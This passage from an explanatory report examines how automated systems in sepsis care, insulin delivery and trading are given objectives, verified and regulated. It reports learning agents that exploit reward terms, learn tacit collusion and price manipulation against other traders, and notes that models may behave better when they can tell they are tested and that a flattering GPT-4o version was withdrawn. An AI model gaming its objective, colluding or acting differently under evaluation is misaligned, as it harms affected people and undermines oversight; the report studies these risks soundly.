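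The reward is another reason for doubt. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, report that the reward subtracts 20 points for a death and adds 1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose. The model can earn that point repeatedly over up to 120 hourly steps, so 21 reductions outweigh the penalty for one death. Earlier trials had shown that vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine. The reward therefore favours vasopressin even if the drug makes no difference to survival.

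When Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every part of the reward the same weight, the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when the model made decisions every two hours instead of hourly. Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights made death count for even less. They suggest a version of the reward in which the smaller rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for a death.

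Some of the evidence supports the model. The result was consistent across the three outside sets of records, and two checks for false associations found none. Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, were associated with worse survival than the doctors' decisions. Murray and colleagues object that these rules start the drug too late to be a fair comparison, since current guidelines and evidence support earlier use.

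In randomised trials, vasopressin and similar drugs had a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), so the benefit may be small or absent. Those trials did not test the model's timing, which could work better. Kalimouttou and colleagues, whose own study included no randomised trials, call for them before anyone uses the model at the bedside. In September 2026, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* still described the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence".

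### Insulin delivery, where the target is measurable

People with type 1 diabetes can already use automated treatment at home. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every five minutes, and a program adjusts an insulin pump. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. International guidelines advise most adults to spend more than 70% of the time in this range, less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL.

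Engineers can write such requirements almost directly in temporal logic. If g is the glucose level and time is in minutes, one requirement might be

G (g < 70 → F[0,30] g ≥ 70)

Under this rule, whenever glucose falls below 70, it must return to 70 or above within half an hour. A program can check any sensor record against the rule without a 90-day wait for the result.

In 2017, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan verified a simple controller that switches between preset insulin rates. They proved that it keeps glucose within a safe range overnight, given a standard mathematical model of the patient's body. The proof doesn't cover a patient who eats during the night or whose body responds differently from the model.

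Approved devices also enforce fixed limits. Control-IQ, an insulin pump program, stops background insulin when it predicts that glucose will fall below 70 within 30 minutes. It can give at most one extra dose an hour to correct high glucose, and only 60% of the calculated amount. In a six-month randomised trial of 168 people, published in 2019, users' time in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. This evidence of benefit is much stronger than that for any of the sepsis policies.

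Being able to measure a patient's condition doesn't make a treatment policy safe if its reward measures something else. In a simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a diabetes policy had accurate glucose readings but gave patients too little insulin because its reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Setting a maximum dose would not have caught this, but a rule that glucose above 250 mg/dL must return to the target range within a few hours would have, because it concerns the patient's condition rather than the amount of insulin.

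Sepsis has no measurement as good as glucose. Doctors disagree about the right blood pressure, and Festor and colleagues call venous pressure a poor guide to fluid volume, though it was the closest one in their data. Engineers could formalise a sepsis rule as precisely as a glucose rule, but they would have less reason to think that a patient who satisfies it is doing well.

### A wrong objective, optimised correctly

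Medical software can also go wrong when its predictions are accurate. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in a 2019 study of a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program accurately predicted each patient's future health costs, which served as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed.

Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. They therefore had to be sicker to get the same score from a program that predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A correct proof that the program predicted costs accurately would have left the harm in place, because the failure was one of validation.

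### Which rules should be absolute

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues against writing hard clinical exclusions only as penalties, and Festor and colleagues' results illustrate its argument. With the 30-point penalty, their retrained system still recommended a hazardous action 18,929 times. Limiting the expected number of violations may not be enough either when a single rare violation can do severe harm. For such cases, *The Evidence Ladder* suggests checks on each action, together with the authority of a clinician.

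The argument is strongest for rules with practically no exceptions, such as never giving a drug to which the patient has a recorded severe allergy. Designers have no reason to let a reward trade off breaking such a rule against other benefits. By contrast, doctors sometimes have good reasons for choosing Festor and colleagues' four hazards. For these hazards, a system could withhold its recommendation until a doctor confirms it and gives a reason. If doctors keep overriding the same rule for the same kind of patient, the rule probably needs an exception.

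## What objectives do trading systems pursue, and what can be verified about them?

Objectives seem easier to state in finance than in other fields because a trading firm can calculate profit every second instead of waiting 90 days for an outcome, but profit so far is a poor guide to risk. Suppose a system sells insurance against a market crash. It earns $1,000 on most days and loses $200,000 on about one day in 100, so on average it loses $1,010 a day. It still has a 60% chance of getting through its first 50 days without a loss, and a firm that looked only at those profits would probably give it more money to trade with.

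Profit also doesn't measure whether a trade is legal. Suppose a fund holds a contract that pays $50,000 for every cent by which a share closes above $20. In the last minute of trading, the fund buys enough shares to push the price from $20 to $20.02, and it loses $30,000 when it sells them the next morning. The fund gains $70,000 overall, so a learner rewarded for profit would do the same with every such contract. Regulators call this "marking the close" and treat it as market manipulation.

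### A reward for selling shares

Many trading systems have the narrower job of carrying out a decision that someone else has made, such as selling a large block of shares. Selling quickly pushes the price down, while selling slowly exposes the owner to price changes in the meantime. A typical reward, which follows a model that Robert Almgren and Neil Chriss published in 2000, subtracts a cost for each:

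R = −Σₖ ηnₖ² − λ Σₖ σ²xₖ²

Here nₖ is the number of shares sold at step k, and xₖ is the number still unsold afterwards. The first term is the cost of pushing the price down, where η measures how strongly the price reacts. The second term penalizes risk, where σ² is the variance of the price between steps and λ is the weight the designer gives to risk.

For example, a fund has to sell 100,000 shares, some now and the rest in an hour. Every 1,000 shares in a batch lower the price of the whole batch by a tenth of a cent, and the price then recovers. The price change over the hour has a standard deviation of about 10 cents. The table shows the best schedule for each of three risk weights.

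| Risk weight λ | Sold now | Sold in an hour | Cost of pushing the price down | Typical gain or loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 0.0003 | 80,000 | 20,000 | $6,800 | $2,000 |
| 0.0008 | 90,000 | 10,000 | $8,200 | $1,000 |

Market data can help the designer estimate η and σ, but not λ, which depends on how much the fund's owners mind a loss. But a simulator that replays recorded prices in effect sets η to zero, because those prices don't react to the learner's orders. With any positive λ, the learner would then sell everything at once, which would cost $10,000 in the real market.

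The reward also includes only the fund's own costs. Selling 80,000 shares at once lowers the price by 8 cents for anyone else selling at that moment, and the formula has no term for their loss.

### Learning to collude

Learning systems that each seek their own profit can learn not to compete with each other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated competing sellers that set their prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an estimated return for every combination of state and action. Without communicating, the sellers learned what economists call tacit collusion. They charged more than the competitive price, and when one undercut the others, a period of low prices followed as punishment before prices gradually rose again.

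Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, looked for the same behaviour in a simulated financial market. In each period, two speculators know what a new asset is worth and decide how much of it to trade. Other traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price based on the total orders. The speculators can see the resulting price but not each other's orders.

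To see what the speculators can gain in a simplified version, suppose a share is worth 12 cents more than its usual price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 1 cent.

| A buys | B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 8 cents | $160 | $160 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 6 cents | $180 | $180 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | 7.5 cents | $202.50 | $135 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, in which neither speculator can gain by changing its own order. Both do better if they hold back, as in the second row, but then each can gain by cheating, as in the third. When both hold back, the people on the other side of the trades lose $360 instead of $320, and the price ends up further from what the share is worth.

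Dou and colleagues replaced both speculators with Q-learning algorithms, each rewarded only for its own trading profit. They ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment, and each session continued until neither algorithm had changed its strategy for a million periods. When there was little random trading, the algorithms' profits rose about three-quarters of the way from the competitive level to that of a perfect cartel, which was roughly 10% above the competitive level. In the simplified example, each would earn about $175.

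Two further tests suggest that the threat of punishment deterred the algorithms from cheating. When the researchers forced one algorithm to trade more aggressively for a single period, both traded aggressively in the next period and earned less than usual. When the researchers hid the previous period's price, so neither algorithm could detect cheating, the extra profit disappeared.

When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms again earned more than the competitive profit, but an algorithm didn't react when its rival traded aggressively. The extra profit came from a flaw in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose an aggressive order has a true average value of 10 points and a cautious one 8. If bad luck pushes the estimate for the aggressive order down to 7, the algorithm stops choosing it and rarely gets a chance to correct the estimate.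 If good luck pushes the estimate up to 13, the algorithm keeps choosing the order, and the results soon bring the estimate back down. Only underestimates last, and they affect aggressive orders most because the results of those orders vary more. Both algorithms therefore become too cautious, which happens to raise both their profits.

Learning can also weaken competition among market makers, who earn the spread between their buying and selling prices. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes simulations by Cont and Xiong in which market makers settled on spreads wider than the competitive level.

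### Learning to manipulate prices

The same three economists then gave their simulated trading algorithms the ability to plan ahead, and added momentum traders, who buy because the price has been rising. Goldstein (2026) summarises the results in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum. After good news about an asset, the algorithms bought together and pushed the price above what the news justified. The momentum traders followed, and the algorithms sold to them before the price fell back.

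Creating a bubble is harder to coordinate than holding back. According to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, speculators no longer have an incentive to cooperate once a large bubble has formed, and if none forms, they have little means of punishing a speculator that deviated. The algorithms in its experiments nevertheless learned price-triggered rules that kept them coordinated without communication. Nobody had rewarded them for creating a bubble, but doing so was profitable in a market full of momentum traders.

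### Would this happen in a real market?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", which to Brown means a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there was no such agreement. They define collusion by its results, as higher profits from less aggressive trading, where each trader could gain for one period by cheating at the others' expense. They also acknowledge that the high-noise case might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' terminology. Brown's objection matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but other traders get the same worse prices either way.

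A more serious objection is that the algorithms learned far too slowly. Dou and colleagues' sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which would take between three and 8,500 years at one trade per second during New York trading hours. They reply that firms usually train such systems in simulation before using them. That answers only part of the objection, because these algorithms learned to collude through long experience of each other, and rival firms don't normally train their algorithms against each other.

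Newer algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that two sellers could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about two days at one trade per second. In 36% of the simulations, the sellers learned punishments strong enough to make a one-period deviation unprofitable. But Frick's sellers set prices for ordinary goods, with no random changes in demand, and a stock market is much noisier. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that some earlier results did not hold when noise was added, and that algorithms that explore more might collude less.

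Goldstein argues that these experiments apply to real markets more readily than experiments on people do, because an algorithm has no awareness of being in a laboratory. But the simulated market can still differ from a real one. The four-legged robot also had no such awareness, yet it failed to walk outside its simulator. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, used a market calibrated to have realistic patterns in returns. Their AI traders behaved broadly like perfectly informed, rational ones, but fell short of that standard in some conditions.

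Nobody has yet shown this kind of collusion in data from a real stock exchange. Doing so would be hard because, as Goldstein points out, researchers can't tell which traders use which algorithms. The simulations are good evidence that a profit objective alone doesn't rule out collusion or manipulation, but they don't show how common either is.

### What people have proved about exchanges

An exchange's rules for matching buyers with sellers are much easier to verify than a trader's strategy, because they are short and exact and depend only on the orders. Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024), in *Double Auctions*, verified the matching rules for call auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a while and then carries out all the trades at a single price. Many exchanges use call auctions to set opening prices.

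Suppose the exchange receives these orders:

| Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|
| 300 shares at up to $10.10 | 200 shares at $9.90 or more |
| 200 shares at up to $10.05 | 200 shares at $10.00 or more |
| 200 shares at up to $9.95 | 300 shares at $10.10 or more |

At $10.00, buyers want 500 shares and sellers offer 400, so 400 change hands. No other single price allows more. Fairness requires the exchange to fill the highest bid completely before it fills any part of a lower one, so the first buyer gets 300 shares and the second gets 100. (Between equal bids, the earlier one has priority.)

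Garg and colleagues wrote a program that matches buy and sell orders and used Coq, a proof assistant, to prove that its result is always fair and always trades as many shares as a single price allows. They also proved that any two results with both properties give every order the same number of shares. An outsider can therefore check an exchange without seeing its code by running the verified program on the same orders and comparing the number of shares traded for each order.

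Garg and colleagues checked one day's trading in 100 large stocks on a real exchange, and their program reported violations in three. In each, the exchange had not matched an order to sell at any price. The order records showed an update to each of these orders at the exact time of the auction, with the exact auction price. Garg and colleagues suspect that the exchange's own system made these updates, perhaps under a rule they didn't know about. When they removed the three orders, the violations disappeared. The program had found a real difference between the stated rules and the recorded trades, but people still had to work out whether it was a fault.

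A proof also can't settle which rules an exchange should have. If each trade could have its own price, all 700 shares in the example could change hands. The first buyer would trade with the third seller, the second buyer with the second seller, and the third buyer with the first seller. The exchange has to choose between a single price and the largest possible volume.

Formal analysis can find faults in the rules themselves. Imandra, a company that sells verification software, modelled the rules of a dark pool (a private trading venue that hides its orders) as the bank UBS had described them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2015. The ranking of orders was not transitive. Order A could rank ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, which leaves no consistent way to decide which order to fill first. The analysis used only public documents, so the fault may have been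 in the description rather than the software. Imandra's co-founder Grant Passmore (2024) notes that the SEC had fined UBS $14 million over unfairness in the pool's design.

### Position limits and manipulation

Some rules for traders are just as easy to check. For example, a firm might require that a system never hold more than 10,000 shares of a company. In temporal logic, this is

G (shares held + shares in open buy orders ≤ 10,000)

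A check on a position limit has to count open orders as well as current holdings. If the system holds 9,000 shares, which is within its limit, and has open orders to buy another 3,000, it could soon own 12,000 and exceed the limit, but a check on holdings alone would not detect this. With a formula that counts both, a program can check each new order before it leaves the firm and block any that would break the limit. This is a simple kind of shield that doesn't need to predict the market.

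"Do not manipulate the market" is much harder to formalise. The fund that marked the close bought shares in the last minute of trading. An index fund, which tries to match a whole market's return, may buy the same number of shares in the same minute because it needs to pay the closing price. The two sets of orders can be identical, so no formula based on orders alone could distinguish them.

In the United States, proving manipulation generally requires evidence of intent. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation puts more weight on effects. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about a price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. Neither test works well for a learned policy. The policy may have no intent in the legal sense, and judging its effect requires estimating what the price would have been without its orders.

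Collusion raises the same problem. Goldstein says regulators have traditionally looked for communication or intent, and the simulated traders had neither. Regulators could test for punishment instead. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes tests in which researchers force one algorithm to cut its price and see whether its rival retaliates. This test would detect the collusion that Dou and colleagues found in quiet markets but miss the collusion in noisy markets, where the algorithms didn't retaliate. A ban on using past prices would be easy to check and would have stopped the collusion in quiet markets, but past prices also have many legitimate uses.

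### Knight Capital

One of the best-known failures in automated trading had nothing to do with a badly chosen objective. In 2012, Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router didn't learn and had no reward. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong:

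1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, the eighth server received the signal and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

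While processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

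A perfect specification of the new code would not have helped Knight. The company could have proved that the code never buys more shares than a customer ordered, but the proof would have applied only to the seven servers running that code, not to the eighth, which still ran the old code.

Knight's unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so enforcing the limit would have stopped the router almost at once. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped it after about 80 seconds, and if losses had grown in proportion, Knight would have lost about $14 million. Such a limit can also block legitimate orders, but a short interruption would have cost Knight far less than the unwanted positions did.

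### Limits that the law requires

The United States already required such limits. Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, brokers with direct access to exchanges must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. They must review the controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that they complied. In that review, Knight mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule.

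The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are more detailed. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must be able to cancel all their open orders at once, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. They must also test algorithms away from the live market before using them. In both places, firms set most of the limits themselves, so a regulator can easily check that a limit exists but must judge whether it is low enough.

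These limits apply to one firm at a time. If 20 firms use similar models and each sells $50 million of the same share at once, the market receives $1 billion of sell orders, even though every firm may be within its limits. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a market can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, if their errors are independent. But systems trained on similar data, or built on the same model, may all make the same error.

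In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, raised the same concern about firms taking similar positions. It also warned that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. A firm's order limits can restrict how much one model contributes to that stress. A supervisor would need to compare orders across firms and know which algorithms placed them to detect that several models are causing it together.

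## How much can testing show without a proof, and what do regulators accept?

Regulators generally let companies use automated systems without a formal guarantee of safety if the other evidence is good enough. Much of that evidence comes from trials in which nothing went wrong, and its value depends heavily on how many trials there were.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and the trials don't affect each other. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5%:

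(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives the "rule of three":

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty sets of 300 trials would have no failures.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct may still have a true injury rate of up to 3%.

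The rule gives an upper limit, which people can mistake for a best estimate. For example, engineers might worry about ten kinds of failure and see none of them in 1,000 trials. The limit for each kind is 0.3%, and the ten limits add up to 3%. But because no failure of any kind occurred, the limit for all ten together is also 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this build-up of pessimism, which also distorts comparisons. A treatment tried on 100 patients has a limit 100 times as high as one tried on 10,000, even if neither has harmed anyone.

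*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including prior knowledge in the estimate. If experience with very similar systems is worth 700 failure-free trials, 300 new ones lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.3% instead of 1%. For a newly trained driving policy, however, somebody has to justify the figure of 700, and a company with a product to sell may set it too high.

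### Road deaths and aircraft failures

In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

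The distance grows if anyone dies during the test:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Estimating the death rate of self-driving cars to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, a distance over which 96 deaths would be expected at the human rate. More common events can be tested with much less driving. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries.

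Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone couldn't demonstrate safety before release. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Google's project, now called Waymo, has since driven 271 million driverless miles, so the distances needed to demonstrate safety are no longer out of reach. But Waymo drove most of those miles after opening its service to the public, too late for them to serve as a test before release.

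Aviation has a much stricter target. Manufacturers must show that any failure that could destroy an airliner is "extremely improbable", which usually means less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies of the system running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

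Adding a backup program doesn't solve the problem. If two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects both, they fail together about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish enough independence to rule out such shared failures. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

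### When the system or its surroundings change

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same. On the strictest view, any change to the software resets n to zero. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets a retrained policy each month. Even if none of the policies ever kills anyone, one month's driving can't bring the limit for the current policy below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 28 times the human rate.

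This seems too harsh, since most updates are meant to be improvements. Software engineers have tried to account for repairs with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the effect of earlier fixes. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure rate fell about fourfold with each repair. At that pace, the program would meet their target after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug would take about four times as long to appear as the one before, so finding the 23rd alone would take around 340,000 years.

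The extrapolation also assumes that future repairs will go as well as past ones. Retraining a neural network is riskier than correcting a few lines of code, because it can change the network's behaviour in situations it used to handle well.

Driving conditions can change too. In an exchange between safety engineers about Kalra and Paddock's figures, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas, 2016) pointed out that test cars must meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers in the comparison. Suppose a car completes a million miles without a crash, 10,000 of them in snow. The limit on its overall crash rate is three per million miles, but in snow it is three per 10,000 miles. If the company then expands to a city where a fifth of the driving is in snow, the overall rate there could be as high as 60 per million miles, 20 times the original limit.

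If a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use, even thousands of trials without a failure are weak evidence that it is safe. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors, call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell that it is being tested.

### Simulation, staged rollout and monitoring

A simulator can provide far more trials than real roads or hospitals, but if it doesn't include black ice, even a billion simulated miles without a crash give no upper bound on the rate of crashes on black ice. The simulator also has to produce dangerous situations about as often as they occur in reality, or the engineers have to know how the frequencies differ and correct for it.

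Fast testing is most useful for systems that make slow decisions. Butler and Finelli estimated that meeting their target would take over a million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only about 16 months for one that receives an input a day and can process each test input in a tenth of a second. A program that recommends sepsis treatment every four hours is also slow. But testers must determine whether each output was correct, as Butler and Finelli note, and in sepsis that is often impossible.

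A staged rollout limits harm while evidence accumulates. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/n, so a company should expect at most about three failures in the next n trials. If a hospital has treated 300 patients without a failure, treating another 300 risks up to about three failures, while treating another 300,000 risks up to about 3,000. Bengio and colleagues recommend a gradual rollout, as in clinical trials, for studying how AI systems affect mental health. The method assumes that early users resemble later ones and that harm appears before the next stage begins. For example, a two-year rollout would not detect that a treatment weakens bones after five years.

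Once a system is in general use, monitoring supplies evidence from real conditions. It works well for car crashes, which people notice and report. An avoidable death in intensive care looks like any other death, so a hospital can detect a small increase in such deaths only by comparing similar patients treated with and without the system. Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on the results. OpenAI could start withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but a doctor can't take back a dose already given.

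### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine proofs with tests. For a warehouse robot, one part might be a proof that a shield keeps the robot at least a metre from people as long as its distance readings are accurate to within 10 centimetres. Another part would be test evidence that the readings are that accurate. If engineers find no larger error in 300,000 independent encounters, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 100,000 on the rate of such errors. With the proof, the engineers still have to test the sensor and the proof's other assumptions, such as how fast people walk, but not everything the robot might do.

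A safety case adds no new data, and the people writing it may overlook evidence against a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but in an official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for it had missed serious dangers, largely because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

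### How much risk is acceptable?

British safety law generally requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a 1949 court ruling about a miner's death, an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. As a rough guide, the Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as normally unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

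Under ALARP, a good test record may not be enough. If a warehouse robot has never hurt anyone but a cheap shield would make it safer, the company should install the shield. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is important for showing that risks are ALARP. Standards are unlikely to require measurement because it isn't practical for every system, so a company that only meets the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

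A second approach compares the system with a competent human, so the result depends on which humans we choose. According to Kalra and Paddock, drunkenness is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. If we remove those crashes from the benchmark but keep the same mileage, the death rate falls to 0.64 per 100 million miles. The distance the system must drive without a death to show that it meets the benchmark then rises from 275 million to about 470 million miles.

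Engineers also match the rigour of development to the severity of a possible failure. The aviation software standard DO-178C sets a number of objectives for each level of severity:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

DO-178C's 71 objectives concern matters such as whether tests cover every requirement. The standard doesn't require developers to measure the software's failure rate, which would be impossible for a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. This is sensible given the limits of testing, but meeting the objectives doesn't establish that the software achieves that rate.

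Some of the objectives also fit neural networks badly. At level A, tests must exercise every condition in the code's decisions. A network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and its behaviour depends on numbers set during training, so a few inputs may run all of the code while leaving most of the behaviour untested.

### Where formal methods count

DO-333, a supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, allows developers to use proofs in place of some tests but doesn't require a proof at any software level. Airbus had already replaced some tests with proofs for parts of the A380's software.

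Railway standards are stricter. EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, "highly recommended" formal methods for software at its two most demanding levels, and a supplier that chose other techniques had to justify the choice. Engineers used formal proofs to develop the safety-critical software for Line 14 of the Paris Métro, a driverless line that opened in 1998.

Railway signalling is unusually well suited to proof. Trains stay on their tracks, much of the necessary information is simple, such as whether a section of track is occupied, and stopping is usually safe. A car in city traffic has few of these advantages. Line 14's software also did not learn its behaviour from rewards.

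### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk until the remaining, or residual, risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't specify who makes that judgment. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* discusses the need for further guidance on applying the Act.

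The article also requires testing before release "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For example, a company might decide in advance that its system must miss fewer than one hazard in 1,000. It can show this with 95% confidence if the system catches every hazard in about 3,000 test cases.

The Act does require companies to state an objective. The documentation listed in *Annex IV*, on the European Commission's site, must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and include signed test reports, details of planned changes and a plan for monitoring after release. A developer could probably describe a sepsis system's objective as "survival at 90 days". The developer would not have to provide a formal specification or prove that the trained policy meets one.

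Most of these requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published.

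The three fields also differ in how the Act treats them:

- Driving: The Future of Life Institute's *Annex I* shows vehicle approval among the areas that the Act covers. But it belongs to a group to which, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. Under *Article 109*, also in the European Commission's text, new EU vehicle rules must instead take the high-risk requirements into account.
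- Medicine: In a proposal from December 2025, the European Commission (2025) sought to change how the Act treats medical devices. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that this would move them to the same group as vehicles. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery there but not medical devices.
- Finance: The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring as an example of a high-risk use. The Act doesn't list share trading as one, and the EU's separate trading rules cover it.

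### Rules for automated vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle drives "safely" if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if the risk of it committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. The Act is therefore less strict than a formula beginning with "always", which would require a car to obey every traffic law on every journey.

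The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to become safer overall. Companies need evidence that their vehicles can meet the standard, but the Act doesn't require them to state a reward function or prove anything about their software. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

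UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane. It contains something close to a formal specification. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 is a braking rate in m/s². If v is 12, the threshold is 1.35 seconds, or a gap of 16.2 metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and its speed stays constant.

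A program can check whether a recorded drive satisfies this rule. But regulators approve a car based on documents, audits and tests, and don't require the manufacturer to prove that the car will satisfy the rule in every case. A broader draft regulation, which a UN working group approved in January 2026, relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use.

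### US guidance on medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI-enabled medical devices before companies can sell them. Depending on the type of device, a company must either provide reasonable assurance that its device is safe and effective or show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA asks for the device's intended use and evidence of its performance but doesn't generally require a formal proof.

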